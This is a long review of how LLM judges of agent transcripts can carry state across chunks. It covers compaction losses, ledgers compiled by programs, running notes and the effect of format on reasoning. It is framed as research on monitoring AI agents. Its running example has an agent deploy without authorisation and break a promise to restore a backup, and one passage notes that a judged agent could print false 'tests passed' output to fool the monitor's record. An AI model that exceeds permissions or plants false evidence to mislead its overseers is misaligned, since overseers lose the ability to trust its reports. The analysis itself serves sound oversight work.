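Factory, which makes a coding agent, tested its own way of summarising long sessions against methods from OpenAI and Anthropic. Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) is thus a vendor's comparison of its product with competitors. It covers more than 36,000 messages from real software sessions. After each compression, an agent answered four kinds of question, about a fact such as the original error message, the files it had changed, what to do next, and why it had made an earlier decision. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six measures, including these:

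| Method | Overall | Technical accuracy | Knowledge of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3.70 | 4.04 | 2.45 |
| Anthropic | 3.44 | 3.74 | 2.33 |
| OpenAI | 3.35 | 3.43 | 2.19 |

All three methods scored lowest on knowledge of files. Factory's summary has a section for files, but it scored only 0.12 points higher than Anthropic's. In a debugging example, Factory's method kept the address /api/auth/login, Anthropic's kept the error code but lost the address, and OpenAI's lost both. These scores are grades, so they don't give the share of file paths that survived. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a program that could measure this directly by extracting paths, error names and similar strings and checking whether each remains word for word.

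Factory attributes its lead to the structure of its summaries, but Anthropic's summaries also have sections. Factory also notes that its method summarises only the new part of the session and merges it into the existing summary, while Anthropic's rewrites the whole summary. This difference could explain the gap as easily as the sections could, and so could differences in the models or prompts. All three methods scored between 4.92 and 4.99 for following instructions, but these scores are little evidence of whether the summaries preserve permissions, because none of the four question types covers what the user had forbidden.

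An agent can recover a lost path by looking at its files again. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), coding agents reread files after every kind of compaction. They did so about 2.4 more times per task with summaries, and 3.8 to 5.0 more times with methods that deleted tool results and left a visible gap. Summaries may have kept more of what the agents needed, or they may have made it harder to notice what was missing. A chunk judge that can't reopen earlier steps can't recover lost details this way, but a visible "details omitted, see step 17" would at least show that the state is incomplete.

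Exact values probably have similar problems. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries discard specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, in favour of general patterns. Yan and colleagues' results for numbers are consistent with this.

### Losses by kind of state

The measurements below come from agents and memory systems, so their application to chunk judges is an inference in every row.

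| Kind of state | Measured loss | Inferred for a chunk judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact paths | Knowledge of files scored 2.19–2.45 out of 5 in Factory's test | The judge may not know which copy of config.yml survives |
| Values | Numbers degraded more easily than other content in Yan and colleagues' tests | The port may become vague or disappear; no test here measured ports |
| Conditions on permissions | Compaction dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions in real sessions; Wang and colleagues' compactors lost 83% of inserted constraints on average | "If the tests pass" may disappear while the permission remains; neither study measured this separately |
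| Unfinished promises | Errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or done reached 78–93% by the fourth round in Liu and Zhao's records | A promise to restore a file may become a claim that the agent restored it |
| Order of events | Errors about when something happened reached 70–91% in the same records | The judge may place a test run before a deployment when it came after; the study measured timing, not order |

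## Experiments comparing raw logs, running notes and compiled state

Most of the compaction tests compare one summary with another. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) compares a wider range of records on the same tasks, including running notes that a model keeps and a structured record that a program keeps. In one experiment, a model answers questions about a session it took no part in, much as a judge would. In the other, an agent relies on the record to finish its own task.

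### A record kept by a program

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce AI Research, call their system a live trace model. It starts with an append-only event log, in which each message, tool call and tool result becomes an entry with a type and a fingerprint of the original text. A program then goes through the events in order and updates a typed state. The state holds the agent's goal, the tool calls still waiting for a result, the files the agent has touched, various counters, and "facts", which are values extracted from tool results. If e_t is event number t and F is the program's update, then

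S_t = F(S_{t−1}, e_t).

Like F, the writer h in a chunk judge builds each state from the previous one and the new material. But F handles one event at a time by fixed rules, so its final state doesn't depend on the chunk boundaries, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests confirm this. When a model writes notes after each chunk, the result can depend on the boundaries, because the model might keep a detail when it reads 30 steps at once and drop it when it reads 60.

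The third layer consists of derived records, such as a digest of each conversation turn. These have versions because a later event can change what an earlier one meant. For example, the program can recognise an interrupted turn only when the user's next message arrives while tool calls are still unanswered. It then writes a new version of the digest and marks the old one as superseded. A chunk judge could revise its early verdicts the same way. The verdict "Configuration handled safely" would stay in the history, but later calls would receive a version that accounts for the deleted backup.

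Finally, the system compiles a separate view for each reader from the same state. A human observer gets a web page with links back to the events. The agent gets a short text with its goal, current activity, counters, files and key facts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the event log a "ledger", but the typed state corresponds to the ledger in the staging example. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a similar program-written record for coding agents, which needs no extra model calls.

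### Answering questions about long sessions

The reader test used 12 of the researchers' own sessions, totaling 112 MB. A program generated 70 questions of six types, about the user's latest request, the number of turns, the most-used tool, the files touched, the last error, and any tool calls without a result. Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all the questions about a session in one call, and a program graded the answers.

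The reader received one of three inputs. The raw tail was the end of the original log, up to a limit of 100,000 characters. The flat log was a condensed listing of the whole session under the same limit, and the compiled view was the text built from the typed state. These are the results for Sonnet 5, with tokens summed over the 12 calls:

| Input | Tokens | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy without the unanswered-calls question | Accuracy on files touched |
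|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tail | 779,000 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Flat log | 479,000 | about 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Compiled view | 57,000 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The fourth column leaves out the question about unanswered calls because it measured very little. In 11 of the 12 sessions there were no such calls, so a reader that always replied "none" would have done as well as any other.

Sonnet used about one-fourteenth as many tokens with the compiled view as with the raw tail, and was far more accurate. Haiku did almost as well with the view (0.85), and the view's lead over the flat log was larger for Haiku, at 0.33. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the full test, the gap between the view and the raw tail was about the same for both models.

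The raw tail was a weak baseline, though. The median session had about 6 million tokens, and fewer than 58,000 of them (about 1%) fit within the limit, so no reader could list the files from the other 99%. The raw tail did much better on the user's latest request (0.83), which usually comes near the end. The flat log is a fairer comparison because it covers the whole session. It recovered most of the file lists but still scored zero on the number of turns.

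A chunk judge differs from all three readers because it would read the entire session, in about 110 pieces of this size. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name a reader that makes several calls as the natural next baseline but didn't test one, so the test can't show whether the view would beat a model that had read everything and kept notes.

The choice of questions matters even more, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed them together with the view, and the view displays each requested item by name. The test therefore shows that a model can find a labelled field, so the accuracy figures are less surprising than they look. A program could answer almost all the questions directly from the typed state, without a model. For this reason, Pakhomov and Nijkamp present the savings in tokens and cost as the result that should carry over to other settings, and only where the schema covers the question. They also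 point out that a designer can increase these savings at will by leaving out of the view whatever the test doesn't ask about.

Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, avoided this problem by measuring task completion instead of answers about the fields. A model read the trace of an agent's attempt at an AppWorld task and wrote rules to help the agent next time. They judged how well the model had read the trace by how many new tasks the agent completed with those rules. In one condition, the model read the raw log. In the other, it started from a short view with each tool call on one line, and followed line numbers to the full text when it needed more.

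Compiled views raised overall completion rates in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points, and the reader used about half to two thirds fewer tokens. The gains in completion are small, amounting to two to seven extra tasks on the set of 168. The token savings are much more convincing. Unlike a judge that receives only a view, the reader could always return to the original words.

Besides changing the layout, this compiler discards text that the surrounding program injects, such as system reminders, before it builds any of the views. That probably helps someone looking for an agent's mistakes, but if a reminder contained an operator's rule, that rule would be missing even from the supposedly full version.

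### Adding up 120 numbers

In the agent test, each file contains a number and the name of the next file. The agent can't search, so it has to open the files one after another and report the total. With 120 files, the results were:

| What the agent had | Correct totals | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled view and the last five steps | 30/30 | $1.59 |
| Full history and its own running notes | 30/30 | $0.97 |
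| Full history alone | 8/30 | $7.13 |

The running notes required only one extra instruction, to write a short note at every step. The costs aren't strictly comparable because the provider charged less for repeated input in the first two conditions, but this doesn't affect the success rates.

The agent with full history failed even though every number was in its context. It had to collect and add 120 scattered values at the end, while an agent with notes added them one at a time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp turned off the model's extended thinking throughout, so full history might do better in ordinary use. In an earlier version of the test, the agent with full history succeeded in all ten runs with 30 files.

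That earlier version also included deliberate tool errors and a less polished view. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used it to try many other arrangements:

| What the agent had, 120 files | Correct totals | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled view and the last five steps | 25/30 | $1.93 |
| Full history and running notes | 26/30 | $1.04 |
| Running notes, with older tool results removed | 10/10 | $2.98 |
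| Full history and a calculator | 10/10 | $14.88 |
| A 15-line tally program and the last five steps | 10/10 | $0.67 |
| Summary with no length limit | 3/10 | $2.84 |
| Full history alone | 7/30 | $7.49 |
| Retrieval of ten relevant earlier steps, and the last five | 0/10 | $1.52 |

The successful arrangements all kept the running total in the agent's context. Retrieval couldn't do this, because it selects the few most relevant steps and a sum needs all of them. Retrieval worked better in the 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge test, where the judge usually needed only the latest steps that involved a particular file. A judge could also use retrieval to check whether the user ever mentioned production, but not to count how often the agent exceeded a limit, because a count, like a sum, needs every relevant step.

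Summaries without a length limit succeeded in 3 of 5 runs at 30 files and 4 of 5 at 60, but only 3 of 10 at 120. With a limit of about 400 words, they failed in all three runs at both 30 and 60 files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp at first tested only the limited version, and an outside reviewer pointed out that the limit caused the failures. Comparing a ledger with a tightly limited note could easily make the ledger look better than it is.

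No other method did better than the tally program, which also had the lowest cost. It uses a simple text pattern to pick the numbers out of the agent's observations, then adds them up. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that the rest of the live trace model contributed nothing to accuracy on this task, but they justify it by the audit trail and its usefulness to a human observer. If evaluators know in advance that they want to count production deployments, a short script may be all they need to carry state for that question.

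### Separating the total from the short context

With the compiled view, a program has already computed the total, and the context is much shorter than the full history. Two further conditions, with ten runs each, tested these differences separately. When the agent had both the compiled view and its full history, it got all ten totals right, at a cost of $7.63 per run. When it had the short view with every individual number but no total, it got only four right, at $2.14 per run.

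The accuracy therefore came from the total, and the shorter context mainly saved money. If the two conditions were equally good, a gap as large as ten against four would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The tidy layout did little here. In the condition without the total, the agent had all the values it needed, each under a label, and still made mistakes when it added them.

Judges may also need to work out which of several port settings is current, or whether a permission has already been used. A program can do some of this work as it records each event. Any advantage its record had over a prose note would then come from the computation rather than its format, since the program could put the same results into prose.

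### Faults in the record

Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed the design by running it, finding out why the agent failed and fixing the cause. They list eleven requirements that came from this process.

| Requirement | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Carry facts as well as references | The view named files but omitted their contents, so the agent kept rereading them |
| Keep every occurrence of a value | Thirty numbers under one name collapsed into the latest |
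| Never shorten a list silently | The view kept the last 40 of about 61 facts, and the totals came out wrong |
| Tie each value to its source | Equal numbers from different files merged into one |
| Let a program keep running totals | The agent made slips when it added 30 numbers |
| Preserve totals when dropping old entries | Early numbers disappeared from a full store |
| Count a reread value once | One reread file added 65 to the total |
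| Use the same name for the same thing | A model filed one quantity under "contribution", "adjustment" and "advancement" |
| Allow for refusals | A safety classifier refused about 37 of 85 extraction calls |
| Check extracted values against the text | A model added a value of 41 that didn't exist |
| State what each total covers | The agent added a number that the total already included |

These lessons come from one development process on one kind of task, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe them as hypotheses. They didn't remove the requirements one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Still, a ledger passed between chunk judges could have most of the same faults.

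A ledger's schema should specify, for each kind of entry, whether a new value replaces the old one or is added to it. The staging port has one current value, so 8081 should replace 8080. Deployments are separate events, so the ledger should keep each one. If the user allowed one production deployment and the agent made two, a ledger that stored only the latest would hide the violation. Permissions need even more care, because the conditional deployment in step 44 adds an exception to "edit only staging" but leaves the rest of it in force.

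Silently dropping entries is worse for a judge than for the agent in this test, because the agent's wrong total at least showed that something was missing. A judge that sees only the last 40 of 61 entries, under a heading that suggests the list is complete, could take a missing permission as evidence that the user never gave it. One version of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own view put the heading "complete list" above a list that had already lost entries.

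Inconsistent names split one item into several. If one call records "staging port: 8080" and the next "dev server port: 8081", the ledger will list both values as current, and a program won't detect the conflict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp fixed this by giving the extracting model the names already in use, which raised a small model's success rate from two thirds to 100%, though with only three runs per condition. A chunk judge could do the same with little extra work, since it already receives the ledger.

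To stop invented values, the program accepts a fact only if it appears word for word in the source. Similarly, in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a model proposes entries with pointers to the trace and a program rejects those without support. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an exact match can't catch an omission or a misreading. In the staging example, "the agent may edit staging" would pass if the program looked only for "edit" and "staging", even though it omits the word "only".

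A stronger model's classifier refused over 40% of the extraction calls in this experiment, even though the text was harmless machine output. A smaller model had no refusals. Judges often look for misconduct, so their transcripts may trigger more refusals. If a program treats a refused call as one that found nothing, the ledger will have a gap where the agent did something suspicious.

### Counting the same step twice

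The coverage requirement came from the compiled view's five failures in the earlier version of the test. The view's total was correct in all five, but the agent also received its last five steps in full, and the total already included some of them. The agent added a number from one of these steps a second time and overshot by 31 to 79.

Chunk judges can make the same error when chunks overlap, which builders sometimes arrange to give each call some context. Suppose that in a variant of the staging example, the tests pass in chunk 2 and the agent makes its one permitted deployment at step 58. Chunk 3 begins at step 56, so both chunks include the deployment. The ledger after chunk 2 contains "production deployments: 1". The third judge sees the same deployment, raises the count to 2 and wrongly reports a violation.

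In general, let C_k be the count through step e_k, the last step of chunk k, and let the next chunk run from step s to step e_{k+1}, where s is no later than e_k. If D(a, b) is the number of deployments from step a to step b, the correct update is

C_{k+1} = C_k + D(e_k + 1, e_{k+1}).

A judge that counts every deployment in its chunk computes C_k + D(s, e_{k+1}) instead, which is too high by D(s, e_k), the number of deployments in the overlap. The entry "production deployments: 1, through step 60" prevents this if the judge takes "through step 60" into account. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp added a similar label to their totals, all five failed runs succeeded, and five previously successful runs still did. On all 30 versions of the task, with tool errors included, the number of successes rose from 25 to 29.

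Storing the step number of each deployment would also work, because a program could then recognise step 58 as a duplicate, but it wouldn't help when a single event spans two steps in different chunks. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma-4-31B has to count a character's visits to a café. In one chunk she approaches the café, and in the next she is sitting at a café table with her food. The model correctly counted the two scenes as one visit, although its prompt didn't mention merging. It could compare the scenes because it had first written a short description of each. A later judge with only "café visits: 1" would have had less to go on, whereas "approached the café, not yet seated" would have made the connection clear.

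### When the answer depends on order

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried a task that their typed state wasn't built for. The agent again opens a chain of files, but this time it adds the first number, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on:

answer = d_1 − d_2 + d_3 − d_4 + …

A plain sum does not help here, because the order of the numbers matters. The sequence 5, 3, 4 gives 5 − 3 + 4 = 6 and the sequence 3, 5, 4 gives 3 − 5 + 4 = 2, but the view's running total would be 12 for both.

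| What the agent had | 60 files | 120 files |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled view and the last five steps | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Full history alone | 6/10 | 0/10 |
| Full history and running notes | 5/5 | 9/10 |

The difference between the view and full history at 60 files could easily be chance, but the advantage of running notes at 120 files is much too large for that. An agent that writes its own notes can switch from tracking a sum to tracking an alternating sum, while the program keeps computing the statistic its designers chose. This is the same limit as schema loss, since rerunning the program would give the same unhelpful total. A version that kept an ordered total might solve the task, but the researchers didn't build one.

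Judges often need to know the order of events. The user's condition authorises deployment only after the tests pass, but a state containing "test runs passed: 1" and "production deployments: 1" is the same whether the agent tested before or after deploying. A ledger's source column can show the order by recording, for example, that the tests passed at step 52 and the deployment happened at step 71. This information is lost if the program drops old entries to save space and keeps only their counts, as the live trace model does when its store is full.

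### Flexible notes and checkable records

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a trade-off between notes written by a model and a record kept by a program. The notes can follow whatever the task requires, but nobody has validated them. The record is the same every time and can be audited, but it is only as general as the quantities it tracks.

An advantage of the program's record is that it can be audited. A separate program recomputed the facts and totals for five of the 120-file runs from the raw logs and found no discrepancies. A free-text note could be checked as mechanically only if its writer had followed a fixed pattern. On the plain sums, though, unaudited notes were as accurate as the program's record and cheaper. The audit trail may be more valuable for a judge, because people are perhaps more likely to challenge its verdicts and ask for evidence than to challenge an agent's sums.

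The scores are also weaker evidence for notes than they appear. In both the plain and the alternating task, the agent with notes also kept its full history, which a chunk judge does not have. The condition with older tool results removed is closer to a chunk judge's situation, and the agent succeeded in all ten runs. However, it could still read every note it had written, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this condition only on plain sums.

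The agent also knew from the start what it would have to report, so it knew what to write down. The first judge in the staging example doesn't know that the backup of config.yml will matter at step 76. A writer can adapt notes only to needs it foresees, but a field for promises might prompt the first judge to record the backup anyway.

Some systems fall between the two. In *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026), a model proposes changes to a fixed set of fields, and a program validates and applies them. In a 200-step warehouse simulation, the agent scored 0.94 with these fields, 0.84 with a running summary and 0.74 with the full transcript. The paper treats the state as a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything from the past that the agent needs. The alternating sums show how that assumption can fail. *StructAgent* (2026) has a verifier approve each change and stores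 values such as file paths with the evidence for them.

An agent can also write its own checks. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that must discover the rules of unfamiliar games. An earlier version kept its memory as prose and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. The later version writes many of its rules as short programs and runs them on the recorded history to find rules that don't match it. A judge could similarly turn the user's condition into a script that looks for a passing test run between step 44 and the first production deployment. The script could be as specific as a note, and a program could rerun it whenever the transcript is available. The judge would still have to translate "if the tests pass" correctly, and none of the experiments here measured how well models do that.

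### From factual answers to verdicts

The readers in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test looked up facts and did not have to judge whether the agent had done anything wrong. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, found that judges need to select the relevant evidence and work out what it implies for the user's request. A judge may correctly find that the requested output exists but overlook an action that makes the run unacceptable. In the staging example, a reader could name every file the agent touched, including config.yml.bak, without noticing that the agent had broken its promise.

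The compiled view would give a judge little help with that promise. It has fields for the goal, files, tool calls and numerical facts, but none for permissions or commitments. Adding those would require extracting them from ordinary language, where fixed patterns often fail. In a variant of the sum task with the numbers stated in sentences, the standard pattern succeeded in none of three runs, while a small model and a pattern written with knowledge of the sentence templates each succeeded in all three. The model added only about two cents per run, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. But permissions would be harder to extract than numbers in three sentence templates, and there would be no final number to check the extraction against.

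A view that leaves out a violation can also produce a judge that looks better than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and gave a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It might seem to have detected many of them. But its input was identical for the faulty run and the clean run it came from, so it flagged the clean runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference:

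paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean originals.

The measure was zero for these four fault types. When the same model had to check every step, it flagged all of the faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Evaluators could apply the same measure to carried state by removing the test run from a transcript in which the agent deployed properly, then building the state for both versions. If the two states are identical and the missing step lies in an earlier chunk, no later judge can tell the cases apart, however capable it is.

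When a ledger field is enough to settle the verdict, a program may be a better judge than a model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 computer-use tasks. A program that read the applications' exact state agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. For instance, the program could detect that an agent had typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell, which is hard to see on a screen. These tasks have checkable end states, so the result supports program-written entries for files and variables more than for permissions.

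Pakhomov and Nijkamp graded their readers by program and used no verdicts from models, partly because they consider models unreliable judges of traces. They cite *TRAIL*, a 2025 benchmark of 148 annotated traces, on which the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. That score is too old to be strong evidence about current judges.

They also do not show how far the contents of the state can be trusted. The view includes text from tool results, and an exact match with the log shows only where a value came from, so the program would accept "tests passed" even if the agent had just printed those words. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments the agent had no reason to do this, since a false entry would only have hurt its performance. An agent being judged might benefit from a false entry, so a judge's ledger should record both the output and the command that produced it.

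## Tests that change only the format of the carried state

Most published differences in results between notes and ledgers come from comparing whole systems, whose builders made all four design choices at once. A fair test of format has to keep the content, writer and length the same, because an extra fact, a stronger writer or a looser length limit can give one format an advantage unrelated to its layout. Kwon's test of brackets against labelled fields started from the same content, but it measured whether hedges survived compression, not whether a judge reached better verdicts.

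### Turning a record into sentences

An experimenter can hold all three nearly constant by writing the state once, as a ledger, and having a program turn it into prose. In the staging example, the production deployment entry would become "The user allowed one production deployment if the tests pass (step 44). The agent has not used this permission, and no tests have run so far." The same judge then reads each transcript twice, once with the ledger and once with the prose, and the experimenter counts how often the verdict changes.

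Researchers working on booking assistants have built converters of this kind. Their systems keep a dialogue state, a record of what the user wants, as slots with values such as (price, cheap) and (area, centre). *Dialogue Summaries as Dialogue States (DS2)* (2022) describes hand-written templates that turn these slots into a summary. For a tourist attraction, the program starts with "The user is looking for an attraction" and adds a phrase for each filled slot, such as "located in the" followed by the area. *TODSum* (2021) gives a summarising model the slots together with the dialogue text.

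A wrong slot value can carry over to later turns, like a wrong ledger entry. If the system records "centre" when the user said "east", it will search the wrong part of town until something corrects the slot. Turning the slots into a sentence wouldn't help, because the template would copy the wrong area. But the user of a booking assistant sees its suggestions and can object, whereas nobody corrects a judge reading a finished transcript.

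Comparing a ledger with prose converted from it tests only how well a judge reads the state. In the staging example, the ledger helped earlier, when its status column prompted the writer to record that no tests had run. To test that effect, an experimenter would give one model the same chunk and word limit in two runs, ask for a note in one and a ledger in the other, and count the facts in each.

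### The same facts under different headings

Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested reading while holding the content fixed. They studied assistants that store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. A stored fact can mislead the assistant. For example, the assistant might treat a user's past purchase of bitcoin as evidence that bitcoin is a good new investment. Liu and Ding therefore separated the choice of which facts enter the model's context from the choice of how to present them.

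In the format test, a model decided once which facts to admit and how the assistant could use them. Those decisions were used in two layouts, one with headings based on permitted use and the other with headings based on type of information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 300 questions on each of four tasks with each layout, and GLM-5.2 graded the answers.

| What counted as a failure | Headings by permitted use | Headings by information type |
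|---|---|---|
| Letting a user's preference distort a factual answer | 22.0% | 19.0% |
| Applying a preference outside its scope | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| Following a stored claim against the evidence | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Failing to use a relevant preference | 17.3% | 19.3% |

Over all 1,200 pairs, the failure rate was 0.8 percentage points lower with headings by information type. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points lower to 1.0 point higher, so an average difference of three points in either direction is unlikely, but a difference of one or two points can't be ruled out. The interval implies that the layouts led to different outcomes in about 130 pairs, with headings by information type doing better in roughly 70 and the other layout in roughly 60. Effects in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel out in the average. Each task has only a quarter of the pairs, so the interval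 for a single task would be about twice as wide.

One of the nine measures, accuracy on factual questions, showed a nominal gain, rising from 73.7% to 77.7% (p = 0.043). With nine measures, one such result could easily arise by chance, and the p-value after correction for the number of tests is 0.39.

Both layouts sort short items under headings, so this was closer to comparing two ledgers than comparing a ledger with a note. On a different set of questions, Liu and Ding also compared facts grouped under topic headings with the same facts pasted in as stored, and found no significant improvement from the grouping. This second comparison tests structure against no structure more directly, though a list of stored facts still isn't a running note.

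Changing the content had a much larger effect. In another test, with the presentation fixed, leaving out the stored facts a model had rated least relevant lowered the failure rate from 42.5% to 25.0% over 200 cases.

The task in which stored claims contradict the evidence most resembles a judge with a wrong entry in its state. The model followed the stored claim more than 80% of the time under either layout, and never when the memory was switched off. New headings are therefore unlikely to stop a judge from following a wrong entry, even if the current chunk contradicts it. However, Liu and Ding turned off the model's extended reasoning, and a judge that reasons before answering might detect more of these conflicts.

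### Five records of the same agent run

*MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built five records of each agent run in the real-world part of *AMA-Bench*, then had Qwen3-32B answer questions from them. The five records of a run come from the same transcript but differ in almost every other way. The full set has 2,496 questions on 208 runs, but these results cover only the runs held out for testing.

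| Record | What the model reads | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Entries that a model wrote for the key turns | 5,700 | 57.7% |
| Turn-indexed store | Original steps, looked up mainly by number | 2,800 | 51.4% |
| Raw windows | Longer stretches of original text, found by keyword | 10,500 | 48.2% |
| Vector index | The five original steps closest in meaning to the question | 3,500 | 46.6% |
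| Knowledge graph | Short statements of how two things are related, each tied to a step | 800 | 32.7% |

Accuracy also varied by question type. With the vector index, it was 50.7% for causal questions, 47.9% for recalling a detail, 44.3% for updated states and 41.8% for questions that required abstraction. Zhao and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of the five records and found that most question types were answered best with more than one record, and that the best combination differed by type.

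A learned rule that chose a single record for each question got 57.0% right, about the same as always reading the summary. MESA, the full system, learns to choose a combination of records for each question. It read 2.8 records on average and got 65.1% right, including 65.8% of the questions about updated states. Reading all five records every time got 63.7% right, so most of the gain over the summary came from reading more than one record. Choosing among them added 1.4 points and saved 41% of the tokens.

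It would be easy to read the table as a win for prose, since the summary did best and the graph, with its fixed pattern of entries, did worst. The graph also gave the model about one-seventh as much text, however, and the summary isn't ordinary prose. Its prompt tells the writer to find the turns where something changed and to make an entry for each, with the turn number and labelled details such as "command", "result", "error" or "location". The writer must copy commands, file paths, identifiers, numbers and error messages exactly. In the staging example, part of it might read:

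> Turn 8. Command: mv config.yml config.yml.bak.
>
> Turn 17. Change: staging port set. Value: 8081.

Here the two formats are nearly the same. The entries have labels, exact values and a source step, as in a ledger, but the writer chooses the labels, so details don't have to fit a fixed schema. For long runs, the system summarises each segment separately and joins the summaries in order, which also avoids repeated rewriting.

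The prompt would still need changes for a judge. It doesn't require the writer to copy the user's instructions exactly, so a condition like "if the tests pass" could be reworded or dropped. Its entries also describe turns instead of items. If the agent changes the port again at step 50, the reader has to find the later entry to know the current value, and permissions have no status showing whether the agent has used them.

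### Does a fixed format harm reasoning?

A judge that keeps a ledger often has to write it in the same call as its verdict. Researchers have disagreed about whether this makes a model's reasoning worse.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, a standard notation for labelled fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of school maths problems in free text and 74.7% when told to use JSON, but only 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. On classification tasks, fixed formats often did no harm and sometimes helped.

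Part of the drop in performance came from the order of the fields. On a task about joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so it answered without working through the problem first. When models answered in free text and then converted the answer to the required format, they did almost as well as with free text alone.

The company .txt, which sells tools for structured output, published a rebuttal in November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that the original study used different prompts for the two conditions. One prompt for the letter task told the model to use a tool but didn't name the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote new prompts and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored 78% on maths, against 77% for unstructured output. It scored 77% against 73% on the letter task, and 44%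 against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The letter task had only 150 questions, so the four-point difference amounts to six answers. These results are good evidence that bad prompts had exaggerated the harm from structured output, but weak evidence for Kurt's stronger claim that structure improves performance.

In newer tests, the harm depends on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic puzzles and writing. When the prompt asked for a format, the six open-weight models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average on the reasoning tasks. Of 144 comparisons for these models, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss from the request alone.

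Most of the loss in the open models came from the request for a format. Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it, but 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant effect already showed one without enforcement. Enforcement did lower GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 59 points when the model had to answer maths problems in XML, another labelled format, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. A program that checks only whether a ledger field contains text would accept such an entry.

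Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a control that earlier tests had lacked, a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt. Here are the average scores over three runs on 100 hard maths problems:

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
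| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss was large, but 49% of its JSON answers hit the limit on output length. With a limit four times as high, its score rose to 84.0%, above the 80.7% for detailed prose in the main test, so there is little sign that JSON itself harmed its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss needs another explanation. Fan suggests that keeping to the format competes with reasoning when a model is close to the limit of its ability.

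The length and complexity of the form also affected scores. Haiku scored 90.3% when the JSON had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and 55.3% with the full set of nested fields. Lee and colleagues probably found no loss for the same model because their format had only those two fields. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the form had only an answer field, and recovered to 58.7% with a reasoning field.

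Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the full-form condition from a separate experiment, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but this is unconfirmed. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition maths, or seven problems out of 133, which could be due to chance.

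In one of Fan's tasks, the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps, which is similar to keeping a ledger. JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on this task by 24 points in a single run, while the other three models' accuracy changed by at most one point. Fan also cites a 2026 causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Reasoning first and filling in fields afterwards

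None of these tests involved judging transcripts, but a chunk judge has to do both kinds of work. In chunk 3 of the staging example, it must work out whether the deployment broke the user's condition and update the value, status and source of each affected entry. A strong recent model can probably do both in one call if the form is short. The risk of error is greater with a cheaper judge or a long form.

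The update rule affects this risk. If the judge returns the whole ledger after every chunk, its output grows with the transcript and could eventually hit a length limit, as Haiku's did. Returning only new and changed entries keeps the output much shorter.

Letting the model reason before it fills in any fields recovers most of the lost accuracy. When Fan told models to reason in free text and then write the JSON, Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, in which software enforces the format only after the model produces a trigger token. For a judge, the simplest version puts a reasoning field before the verdict.

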